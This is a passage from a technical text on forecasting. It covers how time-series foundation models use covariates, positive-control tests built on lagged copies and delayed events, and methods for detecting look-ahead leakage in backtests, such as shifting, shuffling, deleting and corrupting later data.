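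The lower error suggests that Time-MMD's text is informative after all, but it does not prove that the text's content reduced the error. In the Environment domain, one version of REST-TS had an effective rank of 4.85, compared with 2.67 for TaTS, and its error was 4.4% lower. Yet its text representations were less similar to the outcomes, at 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.055 for TaTS. Some of the improvement there may have come from another part of the training method. Replacing the text in REST-TS, as Sridhar and colleagues did in the older models, would test this more directly.

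### Testing covariates in electricity-price forecasts

One way to find out whether a numerical covariate is informative is to give it to several models. Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, ran four foundation models with and without covariates for load, solar, gas and fuel prices. The models forecast hourly prices a day ahead throughout 2025. Pan and Ezzat chose that year mainly to reduce the risk that the models had trained on the outcomes.

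For each day's forecast r, they calculated

d(r) = loss with covariates − loss without covariates

They then applied a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average of d by an estimate of its standard error. A statistic below about −1.64 is evidence at the 5% level that the covariates reduce the loss.

| Model | MAE without covariates | MAE with covariates | Change | Test statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
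| Chronos-2 | 4.698 | 4.105 | −12.6% | −6.34 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.320 | 4.521 | −15.0% | −5.15 |
| TOTO 1.0 | 4.960 | 4.935 | −0.5% | −0.82 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 4.972 | 4.982 | +0.2% | 0.16 |

The results for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS indicate that the covariates were probably informative, although a test of TimesFM-2.5 alone might have suggested otherwise. The covariates did change TimesFM-2.5's forecasts, since its root-mean-square error fell by 4.2%, but that reduction was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether they improved the forecasts.

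One possible reason is how TimesFM-2.5 handles covariates. Bai explains that the model fits a linear regression of the target on the covariates and then forecasts the residuals. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026) points out that a regression on same-time values cannot represent a delayed effect, however good the rest of the model is.

The benefit also depends on the dataset. Pan and Ezzat repeated the comparison on data from a 2014 forecasting competition, scoring each model by its improvement over the competition's benchmark. With covariates, TimesFM-2.5's score rose from 56.7% to 60.0%, while TOTO's fell from 63.5% to 62.3%. TabPFN-TS went from 9% worse than the benchmark to 62.8% better. Pan and Ezzat did not report significance tests for these differences, and some of the models may have seen the competition data in training.

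The tests on the 2025 data are good evidence that two models gained from the covariates as a group, but they do not show which covariates helped or that a bidder could have had the same gain. Pan and Ezzat allow for load forecasts in their general description of the task, but in describing the 2025 dataset they do not specify whether the next day's load and solar values were forecasts or later measurements. If they were measurements, some of the gain came from look-ahead leakage.

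## Sanity checks built on a known relation

When a covariate fails to improve a forecast on real data, either the covariate was uninformative or the model didn't use it. *Foundations without Fundamentals* reports that on GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, adding related series lowered Chronos-2's average scaled error (MASE) from 0.81 to 0.77 and left Moirai's at 0.93. Both models are hard to judge from these results because nobody knows how much the related series could have helped.

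A modeller can avoid the problem by generating the data. If the modeller writes the rule that produces Y from X, then X helps predict Y by construction, and the rule determines how much X can improve the predictions. This is a *positive control*, a check in which a working model should gain from the input.

### Designing the check

1. Choose a rule that links the target to the covariate, for example that Y equals the value of X eight periods earlier, plus noise.
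2. Place everything the forecast needs before the forecast origin. If X leads Y by L periods and the forecast covers H periods, L must be at least H.
3. Calculate the lowest error that any forecaster could achieve, and the error of a forecaster who ignores X.
4. Fit a *reference model*, a simple model that receives the same data as the tested model and shows how much of the relation can be recovered from them.
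5. Run the tested model with and without X. Repeat with longer lags, weaker relations and extra inputs that contain no information.

The second step keeps leakage out of the check. Suppose X leads Y by four days and the forecast covers eight. The values of X that determine Y on days five to eight don't exist yet at the forecast origin. A modeller who supplies them is no longer testing what the model can do with past information.

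The third and fourth steps give different standards. The best achievable error assumes a forecaster who knows the rule, but a model has to infer the rule from a limited history. If the tested model misses the best achievable error and the reference model reaches it, the history was long enough to infer the rule, so the problem is in the tested model. If both miss it, the cause is unclear, because the reference model may be the wrong kind of model for the relation.

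### Same-time and leading copies

The simplest relation is a *same-time copy*, in which the covariate equals the target in every period and the modeller supplies its values for the forecast period too. This is a useful test of the input channel, since it would fail if the software dropped the column or misaligned its dates. It can't show whether the model can forecast, because the model only has to reproduce the numbers it receives.

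A *leading copy* equals the target but runs a fixed number of periods ahead. Suppose Y takes the values 4, 6, 3, 8, 5 and 7 on six days, and X runs two days ahead. At the end of day four the model has

- Y: 4, 6, 3, 8
- X: 3, 8, 5, 7

The last two values of X are the correct forecasts for days five and six. To use them, the model must detect that each value of X matches the value of Y two days later, then assign each one to the right forecast day.

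*Foundations without Fundamentals* introduces SimpleTimeBench, a set of tests built on 28 artificial processes, including straight lines, sine waves, noise and random walks. Each process has 1,024 series, each with 208 periods of history and 48 to forecast. In a preliminary check, the researchers gave Chronos-2 a copy of a random walk with no time shift. The copy included the forecast period, and the model's forecasts were nearly perfect.

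They then gave Chronos-2 a copy of the target that ran 48 periods ahead, without any future values of the covariate. The covariate's last 48 values were the values to be forecast, so an error of zero was possible. Chronos-2's error relative to the last-value rule fell only from 1.02 to 0.98, about 4% of the possible improvement. A relative error near 1 is the right result without the covariate, because a random walk's steps can't be predicted from its past, but with the leading copy it means the model missed almost all the information the covariate provided.

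The results for two other foundation models, Moirai and Toto, are harder to interpret. When the models received the leading copy, Moirai's relative error on the random walk rose from 1.07 to 5.06 and Toto's rose from 1.09 to 4.96. Unrelated covariates raised the errors almost as much, to 4.75 and 4.63. Two different models are unlikely to fail by such similar amounts for independent reasons, so the cause may be a fault in the test's set-up.

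### A river and a share price

The researchers also compared Chronos-2 with a reference model, DLinear, on two real series. DLinear is a linear forecasting model with 840 parameters. They used the last 20% of each series as test data.

The first series was the hourly flow of the Delaware River at Trenton, New Jersey, from March to September 2024. The covariate was the flow at Montague, about 100 miles upstream. The two flows correlate most strongly at a lag of 14 hours, so the researchers forecast 14 hours ahead. The Montague flow is a legitimate leading indicator because the reading is taken before the water reaches Trenton.

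The second was NVIDIA's daily share price from 2020 to 2025. The covariate for each day was the share price 16 days later, and the forecast covered 16 days. No investor could have had this input. This deliberate leak is harmless in a test of whether a model can use a leading copy, but it would invalidate any claim about forecasting the share price.

| Series | Model | MASE without covariate | MASE with covariate | Change |
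| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware River | DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | −24.1% |
| Delaware River | Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | −5.9% |
| NVIDIA | DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 | −62.0% |
| NVIDIA | Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 | −6.3% |

The NVIDIA result is strong evidence that Chronos-2 missed a relation that DLinear, a much simpler model, could learn. DLinear's error was still far above zero, the best achievable, so a reference model's accuracy is only a lower limit on the accuracy the data allow.

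The river result is less clear. DLinear gained more partly because it started from a higher error, and the two models finished almost level, although DLinear's final mean squared error was about 25% lower. DLinear had also trained on earlier data from the same river, whereas Chronos-2 had not. Nobody knows the best achievable error for a real river, so one can't calculate what share of the possible gain either model achieved.

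### A lagged copy with noise

Real relations are rarely exact, so a more realistic rule adds noise:

Y(t) = 0.8 X(t − L) + 0.6 ε(t)

X and ε are standard normal series, independent of each other and across periods. The variance of Y is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so Y is also standard normal. The weights are the same as in the example of the two banks' shares, but X now comes L periods before Y, and the forecaster has it in time.

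The target's own past is useless for predicting it, so a forecaster who ignores X can do no better than predict 0. The mean absolute error is then the average size of a standard normal variable:

√(2/π) ≈ 0.798

A forecaster who knows the rule predicts 0.8 X(t − L) and misses only by the noise, for an error of

0.6 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.479

The possible gain is therefore 0.319, or 40% of the error without X. The share of it that a model captures is

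share = (MAE without X − MAE with X) / (MAE without X − best achievable MAE)

In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five foundation models: Chronos-2, TiRex-2, Google's TimesFM-3, Hitachi's CITRAS-FM and t₀. Each model received 512 periods of both series and forecast the next eight. At lags of 8 and 16, the history already contained every value of X that the forecast needed. Each lag had 1,280 test windows, on which the best achievable error was 0.482, slightly above its theoretical value.

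The main reference model was a sparse linear regression, which gives most inputs a weight of zero. Choi and colleagues fitted it separately to each window's history without specifying the lag. They did not run it without X, so its share in the table is based on the error of always predicting 0.

| Model | Lag 8: without X | Lag 8: with X | Share | Lag 16: without X | Lag 16: with X | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
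| Chronos-2 | 0.801 | 0.540 | 82% | 0.803 | 0.615 | 59% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.801 | 0.796 | 2% | 0.802 | 0.799 | 1% |
| TiRex-2 | 0.801 | 0.799 | 1% | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0% |
| t₀ | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0% | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0% |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.804 | 0.801 | 1% | 0.805 | 0.803 | 1% |
| Fitted reference | 0.800 | 0.493 | 97% | 0.801 | 0.491 | 97% |

The reference captured 97% of the possible gain at both lags, so 512 periods were enough to find the relation. An even simpler reference, which picks one lag and fits a single coefficient, chose the true lag in every window. Chronos-2 found much of the relation but did worse when the lag doubled, and the other four models found almost none of it.

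If the lag is shorter than the horizon, the best achievable error rises. With a lag of 4 and the same eight-period forecast, the history determines only the first four periods, so the best achievable average is (0.479 + 0.798)/2, or about 0.638. Chronos-2 scored 0.684 in this case, capturing about 72% of the possible gain. Using 0.479 as the best achievable error would understate that share as 37%.

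The possible gain also depends on the strength of the relation. If β replaces 0.8 and the noise is scaled to keep the variance of Y at 1, the best achievable error is √(1 − β²) times the error without X. The error can fall by up to 20% when β is 0.6, but only by about 8% when β is 0.4. A small gain can be a good result when the relation is weak.

### Passing at lag 0 and failing at lag 4

Choi and colleagues also ran versions that gave the models future values of X as well as its history. The models then had all the information they needed at every lag, including lag 0, where the test resembles a same-time copy with added noise. The table shows mean absolute error, and the best achievable value is about 0.48 in every column.

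| Model | Lag 0 | Lag 4 | Lag 8 | Lag 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos-2 | 0.492 | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.587 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.486 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.779 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.494 | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.730 |
| t₀ | 0.501 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.784 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Fitted reference | 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.490 |

At lag 0, four of the five models came close to the best achievable error. At a lag of only four periods, t₀ lost all the benefit from the covariates and TimesFM-3 lost most of it. A modeller who tested these models only with same-time inputs would have concluded that they use covariates well.

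### Why two studies disagree about Chronos-2

SimpleTimeBench suggests that Chronos-2 ignores leading covariates, while the lagged-copy test suggests that it uses them fairly well. The two tests differ in the process, the lag and the horizon:

| | SimpleTimeBench | Lagged copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Random walk and others | Independent noise |
| Lag | 48 | 8 or 16 |
| Horizon | 48 | 8 |
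| History | 208 | 512 |

The last value is already a fair forecast of a random walk, whereas X is the only useful input when the target is noise. Yet a leading copy brought Chronos-2 no measurable improvement on SimpleTimeBench's independent normal noise either, where its error stayed at 1.00 times that of the historical mean. The type of process therefore does not seem to explain the result.

The lag is a better candidate. In the lagged-copy test, Chronos-2's share of the gain had already fallen from 82% at lag 8 to 59% at lag 16. Choi and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the lag from the model's internal representations. The probes were correct in 97% of cases at lag 8, 94% at 16, 61% at 32 and 42% at 64. These results are consistent with the model losing information about a relation as the lag grows, but they do not prove that the information was missing.

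The shorter history probably made SimpleTimeBench harder too. With a lag of 48, a history of 208 periods contains only 160 matching pairs of X and Y, compared with 504 for a lag of 8 in a history of 512. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. For a practical forecast, the relevant check is the one whose lag, horizon and history are closest to the forecast's own.

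### Measuring the response directly

A gain in accuracy does not show which input values the model used. Choi and colleagues therefore changed the historical values of X one at a time, by 0.5 up and 0.5 down, and recorded how each of the eight forecasts moved. Let J(h, j) be the average change in forecast h for each unit of change in the value of X that determines period j. In the ideal case only forecast j moves, by β. The response error is

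E = ‖J − βI‖ / ‖βI‖

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A perfect response has an error of 0. A model that ignores X has an error of 1, and one that responds at half the right strength in the right places has an error of 0.5. Moving every response to a wrong period gives √2, or about 1.41, which is worse than ignoring X.

Chronos-2's response error was larger when the relation was weaker. With future values supplied, the error rose from 0.19 at β = 0.6 to 0.70 at β = 0.4 for lag 8, and from 0.45 to 0.80 for lag 16. For t₀ and CITRAS-FM, it stayed close to 1 throughout. However, J is an average over many windows, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

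### Better forecasts from uninformative inputs

At lags of 8 and 16, future values of X can't help a forecaster who already has the history, because every value that matters came before the origin and later values of X are independent of them. Yet supplying future values at lag 8 lowered TiRex-2's error from 0.799 to 0.668, about 42% of the possible gain, and TimesFM-3's from 0.796 to 0.755.

The added values contain no information about the target, so they cannot leak it. The response errors of both models also fell, so the models were making better use of the *historical* values of X. Probes inside TiRex-2 showed the same effect. The share of variation they could recover in the relevant past values of X at lag 8 rose from almost none (R² of 0.001) to about half (0.505) when future values were added. This may be because TiRex-2 reads a covariate backwards as well as forwards when it has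 the covariate's future values.

The uninformative values also affected the models' forecasts. Choi and colleagues kept the histories fixed and drew eight new sets of future values for each window. The forecasts should not have changed, but at lag 8 pairs of forecasts differed by an average of 0.128 for TiRex-2 and 0.162 for Chronos-2. For TiRex-2, the better use of history outweighed the effect of noise in the future values.

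Future values slightly raised the average error of t₀ and CITRAS-FM. They also raised Chronos-2's error to 0.185 when Y was an exact copy of X at lag 8, while the fitted reference had an error of 0.001.

### Responses to delayed events

Many useful covariates matter only occasionally. A burst of rain upstream, for example, may not affect a river for hours, then raise it for several more. Choi and colleagues imitated this with a covariate that shows a brief spike, dip or combined pulse. After a delay, the target rises, falls or does both over about twelve periods. The three triggers and three responses give nine versions of the test.

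Each history of 768 periods contained nine examples of the trigger and its response. It also contained false triggers with the opposite sign, which had no effect. The researchers then made two forecasts, one with a final trigger and one with that trigger removed. If D is the difference between the forecasts and Q is the true response, the response gain is

G = Σ D(h) Q(h) / Σ Q(h)²

A gain of 1 (100%) means the response had the right strength along the true pattern, and a gain of 0 means it had no component along that pattern. The reference was a regression designed to detect rare, large events, so it had a built-in helpful assumption about the form of the relation but was not given the delay or the shape of the response.

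| Model | Delay 0 | Delay 16 | Delay 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted reference | 68.6% | 71.3% | 67.0% |
| Chronos-2 | 46.8% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| TimesFM-3 | 53.3% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.8% | −0.5% | −0.1% |
| t₀ | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The true response always began around the 25th forecast period, so the trigger was in the supplied future for the two shorter delays and in the history for the longest, 64 periods. That shift could explain some of the decline at 64, but not the drop for TimesFM-3, which was already severe at a delay of four. When the researchers moved the trigger and response together through 32 positions, the gain at a delay of four never exceeded 23% of the gain at zero delay.

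At a delay of 64, probes on the internal representations that feed the forecast distinguished real triggers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.93 for Chronos-2 and 0.99 for TimesFM-3. The representations therefore contained information about the triggers, but as with Bai's hidden series, it had little effect on the forecasts.

### Can fine-tuning repair the failure?

SimpleTimeBench fine-tuned Chronos-2 on leading copies of noise and random walks. Its relative error on the random walk fell from 1.02 to 0.77, still far from zero. Training it on all 28 processes together improved the relative errors by only 1–2%, and the paper suggests that the architecture may be too limited to learn so many patterns at once.

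Results from Choi and colleagues make it less likely that the architecture strictly limits Chronos-2's use of delays. They fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on events with delays from 0 to 48, and its average response gain over that range rose from 21% to 102%. Removing the examples from the history reduced the gain to 3%, so the model had probably learned to use those examples rather than a fixed delay.

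The skill didn't extend far beyond the training range, however. The gain was 38% at a delay of 56, 10% at 64 and slightly negative at 80. Fine-tuning also raised the model's loss on 26 ordinary forecasting tasks by 10.7% on average. So a developer could produce a model that does very well on a published sanity check but forecasts worse elsewhere.

### Adding duplicates and irrelevant series

The last part of the design adds inputs known to add no information. Choi and colleagues generated a slowly changing hidden series and made both the target and a covariate noisy measurements of it. They then increased the number of covariates from one to 16 by adding independent measurements of the hidden series, copies of the first covariate, or unrelated series with similar behaviour. Only the independent measurements add information. The table shows the change in each model's error relative to using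 a single covariate.

| Model | 16 independent measurements | 16 copies | 1 measurement and 15 unrelated series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos-2 | −0.8% | +1.0% | +1.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | −2.6% | +0.3% | 0.0% |
| TiRex-2 | −0.3% | −0.1% | +1.0% |
| t₀ | −0.9% | 0.0% | +0.6% |
| CITRAS-FM | −0.6% | −0.5% | +0.1% |
| Fitted reference | −2.8% | 0.0% | +0.3% |
| Best achievable | −3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

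TimesFM-3 came closest to the reference here, although it had failed the lagged-copy test. Chronos-2 made poor use of the extra measurements and did worse with copies, though its results varied considerably between data sets. Its error was lower with four independent measurements than with 16. The ranking of models therefore depends on which relation is built into the check.

The reference in this table models the hidden series using the correct general form. It deletes exact copies before fitting, so its zero in the third column was guaranteed. A reference model has to suit the relation being tested. The sparse regression that did so well on the lagged copy was a poor reference here, and unrelated series harmed it more than they harmed any of the foundation models.

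### Inputs that become unreliable

Choi and colleagues also gave the models a covariate with a clean history but future values from an unrelated series. Chronos-2's error was 1.259, compared with 0.802 without the covariate and 0.589 with correct future values.

The fitted reference, a statistical model of the two series, behaved almost identically to Chronos-2, with errors of 1.238, 0.791 and 0.582, so this result does not by itself show a serious fault in Chronos-2. Any forecaster that has learned to rely on an input will do worse when that input fails without warning. CITRAS-FM was affected much less (0.865), partly because it relied less on the covariate. Its error with correct future values was 0.694.

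The mean absolute error can hide this kind of damage. In a test on real wind turbines, each model first predicted the wind speed and then used its own prediction as a known-future input for power output. This slightly improved the average error of all five models. But TimesFM-3's 80% prediction intervals contained the outcome only 25.5% of the time, down from 71.8% when it forecast both series together. Treating a predicted wind speed as certain made the intervals far too narrow. Supplying 100 possible wind paths and combining the resulting forecasts raised this to 72.5%.

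### Same-time formulas and TabPFN-TS

A same-time test can be demanding if the relation is more complicated than a copy. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Simple Target-Covariate Relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, gave two models the covariates' values for both the history and the forecast period. In one test, the covariate was a copy of the target. In another, the target was a fixed formula of three real series:

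target = √traffic + electricity − solar²

The table shows mean squared error after rescaling each series by the mean and standard deviation of its history. The forecast covered two weeks when the history was eight weeks of hourly data, and one day when the history was one day.

| Test | History | Chronos-2: without → with covariates | TabPFN-TS: without → with covariates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
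| Copy of electricity use | 8 weeks | 0.204 → 0.009 | 0.237 → 0.006 |
| Copy of solar output | 8 weeks | 0.150 → 0.046 | 0.242 → 0.000 |
| Copy of solar output | 1 day | 1.324 → 0.833 | 1.888 → 0.357 |
| Formula | 8 weeks | 0.188 → 0.194 | 0.238 → 0.001 |
| Formula | 1 day | 0.558 → 0.563 | 1.680 → 0.116 |

Without covariates, Chronos-2 forecast better than TabPFN-TS, but TabPFN-TS made better use of covariates in 11 of the 12 copy tests and in every formula test. The formula test is more revealing because Chronos-2 could reproduce a copy reasonably well, yet its forecasts got slightly worse when it was given three inputs that exactly determined the target.

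The one-day results show that even a copy test needs enough history. Twenty-four hourly values provide little evidence that the two columns will stay equal, and both models made large errors although their input included the correct values.

TabPFN-TS has an advantage in these tests because a same-time formula is the kind of regression problem it was built for. Berthelier and colleagues examined this by making the target depend on its own previous value as well as on the covariates. As they strengthened the dependence on the previous value, Chronos-2 increasingly outperformed TabPFN-TS.

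TabPFN-TS discards covariates that have no future values, so a leading copy supplied without them would reverse the result. Shifting the covariate to later rows would again fix this, but the modeller would have to know the lag, and finding the lag is a large part of what a leading copy is meant to test.

### Strengthening relations in real series

Artificial data give exact answers but may not resemble any data the model will be used on. Choi and colleagues partly addressed this by inserting their delayed events into real records of electricity load and wind power, where the models' responses also weakened as the delay grew. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by strengthening relations that already exist in real data.

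Their method first looks for evidence of predictive dependence on a covariate. The evidence must hold on later parts of the history, not just the part used for fitting. Suppose the fitted relation has a lag τ, a coefficient β for the covariate and coefficients a(k) for the target's own past values. The method then adds a series δ to the target:

δ(t) = Σ a(k) δ(t − k) + (λ − 1) β [X(t − τ) − X(0)]

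The factor λ, between 1.25 and 2, sets how much stronger the relation becomes. The first term lets each added effect persist as the target's own movements do. The covariate stays unchanged. The researchers then refit the relation and reject the series unless the coefficient has risen by at least 20% and the forecast period has changed measurably.

They compare the change in a model's forecasts with the change in the target. As with the response error, 0 means the two changes match and 1 is the score of a forecast that doesn't change. But δ alters the target's history as well as its future, so a model could follow the change without using X. They therefore also measure how much the error rises when they remove the covariate.

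Most of these increases were near or below zero, so the covariates seldom helped, even where the method had found a relation and strengthened it. Among the few exceptions, removing the related series raised Toto 2.0's MASE by 0.44 in the tests of lagged relations between series, and removing the covariate raised TimesFM-2.5's by 0.41 in the tests of covariate response. The tests do not include a best achievable error, because nobody knows the full process behind a real series. A small increase could still mean that the target's own past contained most of the useful information.

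Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Chronos-2 on the strengthened series, including series with stronger trends and seasonal patterns. Training it only to match the changes in the target reduced the response error on held-out series by 20.8% but raised the forecast error by 11.8%. Training it on both measures reduced the response error by 20.4% and the forecast error by 3.8%.

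## Tests that expose leakage

On real data, nobody knows how much an input can help, so a sharp fall in the error may come from a useful input or from a leak. Some tests for telling these apart need only the finished data table. Others rerun the code that produced the table, or change which predictions count towards the score.

### Shifting the inputs back one period

The quickest test takes three steps:

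1. Replace each covariate value with the value from the period before, and leave the target where it is.
2. Refit the model and score it on the same periods.
3. Compare the errors before and after the shift with each other and with the naive baseline.

If accuracy hardly changes after the shift, the model did not depend on the newest values, so a simple same-period leak is unlikely. If accuracy falls sharply, the newest values produced the gain, but the cause may be a real, short-lived signal. With daily totals, accuracy falls in much the same way whether the input has a real one-hour lead or only a same-day link, as with the two banks. The shift also causes false alarms for inputs known in advance, such as tomorrow's wind forecast, which it replaces with today's. The modeller should leave those columns unshifted.

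Shifting a column by one period may not remove a leak that spans several periods. Suppose the target is independent from day to day, and the column's value for day t is the target's average over days t − 3 to t + 3. Its correlation with Y(t) is 1/√7, or 0.38. After a one-day shift, the window covers days t − 4 to t + 2, which still include Y(t), so the correlation is unchanged. It falls to zero only at a shift of four days. Repeating the test with several shifts would reveal this leak, and the shift at which accuracy drops suggests how far into the future the column's data extend.

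A shift can also repair a leak. temporalcv's *Common Pitfalls and Best Practices*, a guide to a software library for testing time series models, notes that a rolling average includes the current value by default, so a rolling average of the target leaks. It recommends moving the series back one period before averaging.

### Shuffling the targets or the inputs

In a shuffle test, the modeller puts the target values in random order and repeats the whole procedure, perhaps a hundred times. Shuffling destroys any real relation between the inputs and the target, so the model should score about as well as guessing.

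One test for leakage is to shuffle the outcomes among the cases and repeat the evaluation. If the model's predictions are clearly better than chance, the evaluation is faulty. Suppose a researcher has 100 patients and 10,000 columns of random noise, and picks the 20 columns that correlate best with the outcome before splitting the data into training and test sets. Some columns will match the outcomes by luck in both sets, whatever order the outcomes are in, so even shuffled outcomes look predictable. The test reveals this fault only if the researcher picks the columns again after each shuffle.

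Modellers also compare the real score with the shuffled ones, but the result is easy to misread. The check in temporalcv halts whenever a model beats the shuffled baseline at the 5% level. According to the guide, a halt means only that there is some signal, which could be a legitimate pattern or a leak. A model with a leaking input beats the baseline because shuffling also breaks that input's link with the target. A forecast that merely repeats the last value of a slow-moving index beats it too.

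In simulations by Korkmaz, this comparison separated leaks from real signal poorly. His bioLeak software tests whether a model's predictions match the real outcomes better than shuffled ones. He applied it to 9,000 artificial datasets, either clean or with one of four leaking columns added. The table shows how often the test was positive, and how much each leak raised the AUROC on average when there was also real signal.

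| Leaking column | No real signal, 100 cases | Real signal, 100 cases | Real signal, 1,000 cases | Increase in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 57% | 100% | – |
| Average outcome of the same subject | 85% | 93% | 100% | 0.089 |
| Average outcome of the same laboratory batch | 89% | 95% | 100% | 0.093 |
| The outcome plus a little noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.244 |
| A later value of a biomarker | 9% | 65% | 100% | 0.028 |

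With real signal and 1,000 cases, the test was positive for every clean dataset. Look-ahead leakage, in the last row, was the hardest to detect. In the runs without real signal, the later biomarker value contained no information about the outcome, so the 9% there is the false-alarm rate. Korkmaz cautions that the ranking of the leaks depends on how he simulated them.

He found the same problem in real data on the survival of 2,015 ovarian cancer patients. A careful analysis reached an AUROC of 0.610, and one with three leaking columns and a weaker split reached 0.810. Both had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

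bioLeak also scans each column for an implausibly close match with the outcome. In the simulations, this scan flagged the outcome with a little noise in all 50 runs, but it never flagged the other three leaks. In the cancer data, where one leaking column was the outcome with more noise, the scan missed that as well. The column scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation, and the threshold was 0.9. A second scan, which considers all the columns together, did distinguish the leaky analysis from the careful one. However, when the simulated data contained real signal, the second scan was positive for clean datasets too. Korkmaz states that the package cannot prove the absence of leakage.

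Shuffling one input at a time while keeping the target unchanged measures how much the model relies on each input. This shows which columns to investigate first, but it cannot identify a leak.

### Deleting later data and recomputing the features

The modeller can test directly whether a feature depends on later data by computing the features from the full table, deleting everything after a chosen date, and computing them again. The two versions should be identical up to that date.

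Suppose an index closes at 100, 102, 101 and 104 on four consecutive days, and a feature is each day's close minus the average of the series. The four-day average is 101.75, so the first day's feature is −1.75. Removing the fourth day changes the average to 101 and the first day's feature to −1, which shows that the feature depended on later data.

Such errors are a particular risk in a *backtest*, which replays past data to test how a forecast or trading strategy would have performed. *Lookahead analysis*, from the documentation of the trading program Freqtrade, explains that a Freqtrade backtest calculates all indicators for every timestamp at the start. Freqtrade's tool runs a series of backtests to find indicators that use later prices.

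Rerunning code is a more reliable way to find leakage than reading it. Flox's lookahead detector searches the code of trading strategies for references to later rows. According to its documentation, it misses functions that use later rows internally and stored values that came from later prices. The documentation therefore recommends also running the strategy without the last K rows and checking that the earlier signals are unchanged.

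The deletion test does not detect a same-period leak. If a model uses a day's member prices to predict that day's index level, deleting all later days leaves the prediction unchanged. The test also misses revised figures if the modeller deletes by reference date. For example, deleting data for all months after January 1990 would keep the 5.4% unemployment rate for that month, although the figure dates from 1996. Deleting by release date solves both problems if the release dates were recorded. Deleting data cannot remove outcomes from a pretrained model's weights, so the date-only recall test is also needed.

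### Corrupting later values

Instead of deleting later values, the modeller can change them and see whether the forecast moves. Gonzalez Lopez de Murillas (2026), in *Spotting Leakage Before It Wrecks Your Backtest*, describes a version with three runs:

1. Run the backtest normally and keep the forecast.
2. Corrupt every value that became known at or after the start of the forecast, then retrain the model and forecast again. The forecast should stay the same, apart from rounding.
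3. Corrupt the values known before the start instead. This time the forecast should change.

The third run is needed because the forecast would also stay the same in the second run if the corrupted data never reached the model. The comparison must use the forecasts rather than their errors, because corrupting the later target values changes the errors even if the forecasts stay the same.

In one example, a model forecasts energy demand for March 2026 from temperatures. Corrupting the later weather data changed the energy forecast. The code had selected weather forecasts published at or before the start of the period, instead of only those published before it. Deleting an equals sign fixed the leak.

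The corruption multiplies each value by a different random factor between 5 and 15. If the factor were constant, the predictions of a model that rescales its inputs might not change. Multiplication leaves zeros unchanged, so rainfall values on dry days would not be corrupted. Adding random amounts would change those values too.

If the second run changes the forecast, the cause may be a leak or an unfixed random seed. An unchanged forecast doesn't rule out a leak, because the model may still have access to later data that it did not use in that run. The test also depends on correct availability times. The example code treats each demand reading as known the moment it occurs. If readings arrived two days late, the test would wrongly leave the last two days' readings uncorrupted.

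### Tracing dependencies with gradients

For a neural network, the modeller can find out which time steps affect a forecast without changing any data. The software that trains the network already calculates gradients, which measure how much an output changes when a number used to compute it changes slightly. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a 2019 guide by Andrej Karpathy, recommends using gradients to check which inputs an output depends on. The modeller picks one output, calculates its gradient with respect to the input at every time step, and lists the steps where the gradient is not zero.

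Suppose a model forecasts Y(t) as

Ŷ(t) = [X(t−1) + X(t) + X(t+1)] / 3

The derivative is 1/3 at each of the three steps. If X becomes known only at the end of each period and the forecast origin is t − 1, the derivatives at t and t + 1 should be zero. One calculation covers every time step, whereas the corruption test would need a separate run for each.

A non-zero derivative is strong evidence that the output depends on that step, but a zero derivative does not rule out dependence. Suppose the forecast is +1 when X(t+1) is positive and −1 when it is negative. The forecast depends entirely on a later value, but its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. Many networks also contain units that stay at zero over a range of inputs, which can make the derivative zero there, so the modeller should repeat the calculation with different inputs.

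The calculation covers only the network, so if an earlier script copied tomorrow's price into today's row, the list of time steps would still look correct.

### Recording the latest timestamp behind each feature

A program can also record the origin of its features as it builds them. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, designed such a protocol for models that predict early in a course whether a student will pass. For a prediction on day t, their protocol, LEAP, works as follows:

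1. Delete all records after day t from every source table.
2. Only then join the tables and calculate totals and averages.
3. For each student and each group of features, record the latest timestamp among the records used.
4. Stop the program if any of these timestamps is later than t.

The order matters because a total calculated before the deletion could include clicks from the rest of the course.

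Lê and colleagues tested LEAP on 32,593 enrolments from the Open University. On day 7, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.715 with LEAP and 0.967 when they deliberately included later records. Adding only the later assessment records raised it to 0.962. The best model with LEAP reached 0.860 on day 56, so the leak made a prediction on day 7 look more accurate than a legitimate one seven weeks later.

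When the program stops, it reports the feature group and the offending date. But it can miss leakage if a timestamp is earlier than the date the information became available. The Open University data record when a student submitted an assignment but not when the grade came out, and Lê and colleagues assumed that each grade was available on submission. If marking took two weeks, grades would leak into the features without any timestamp exceeding t. This matters most for the later predictions, since by day 56 the average grade was the most influential feature. Alfalah's audit of electricity forecasts avoids the problem by using recorded publication and finalisation times, but many datasets don't record these times.

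### Scoring only the predictions made before clinicians acted

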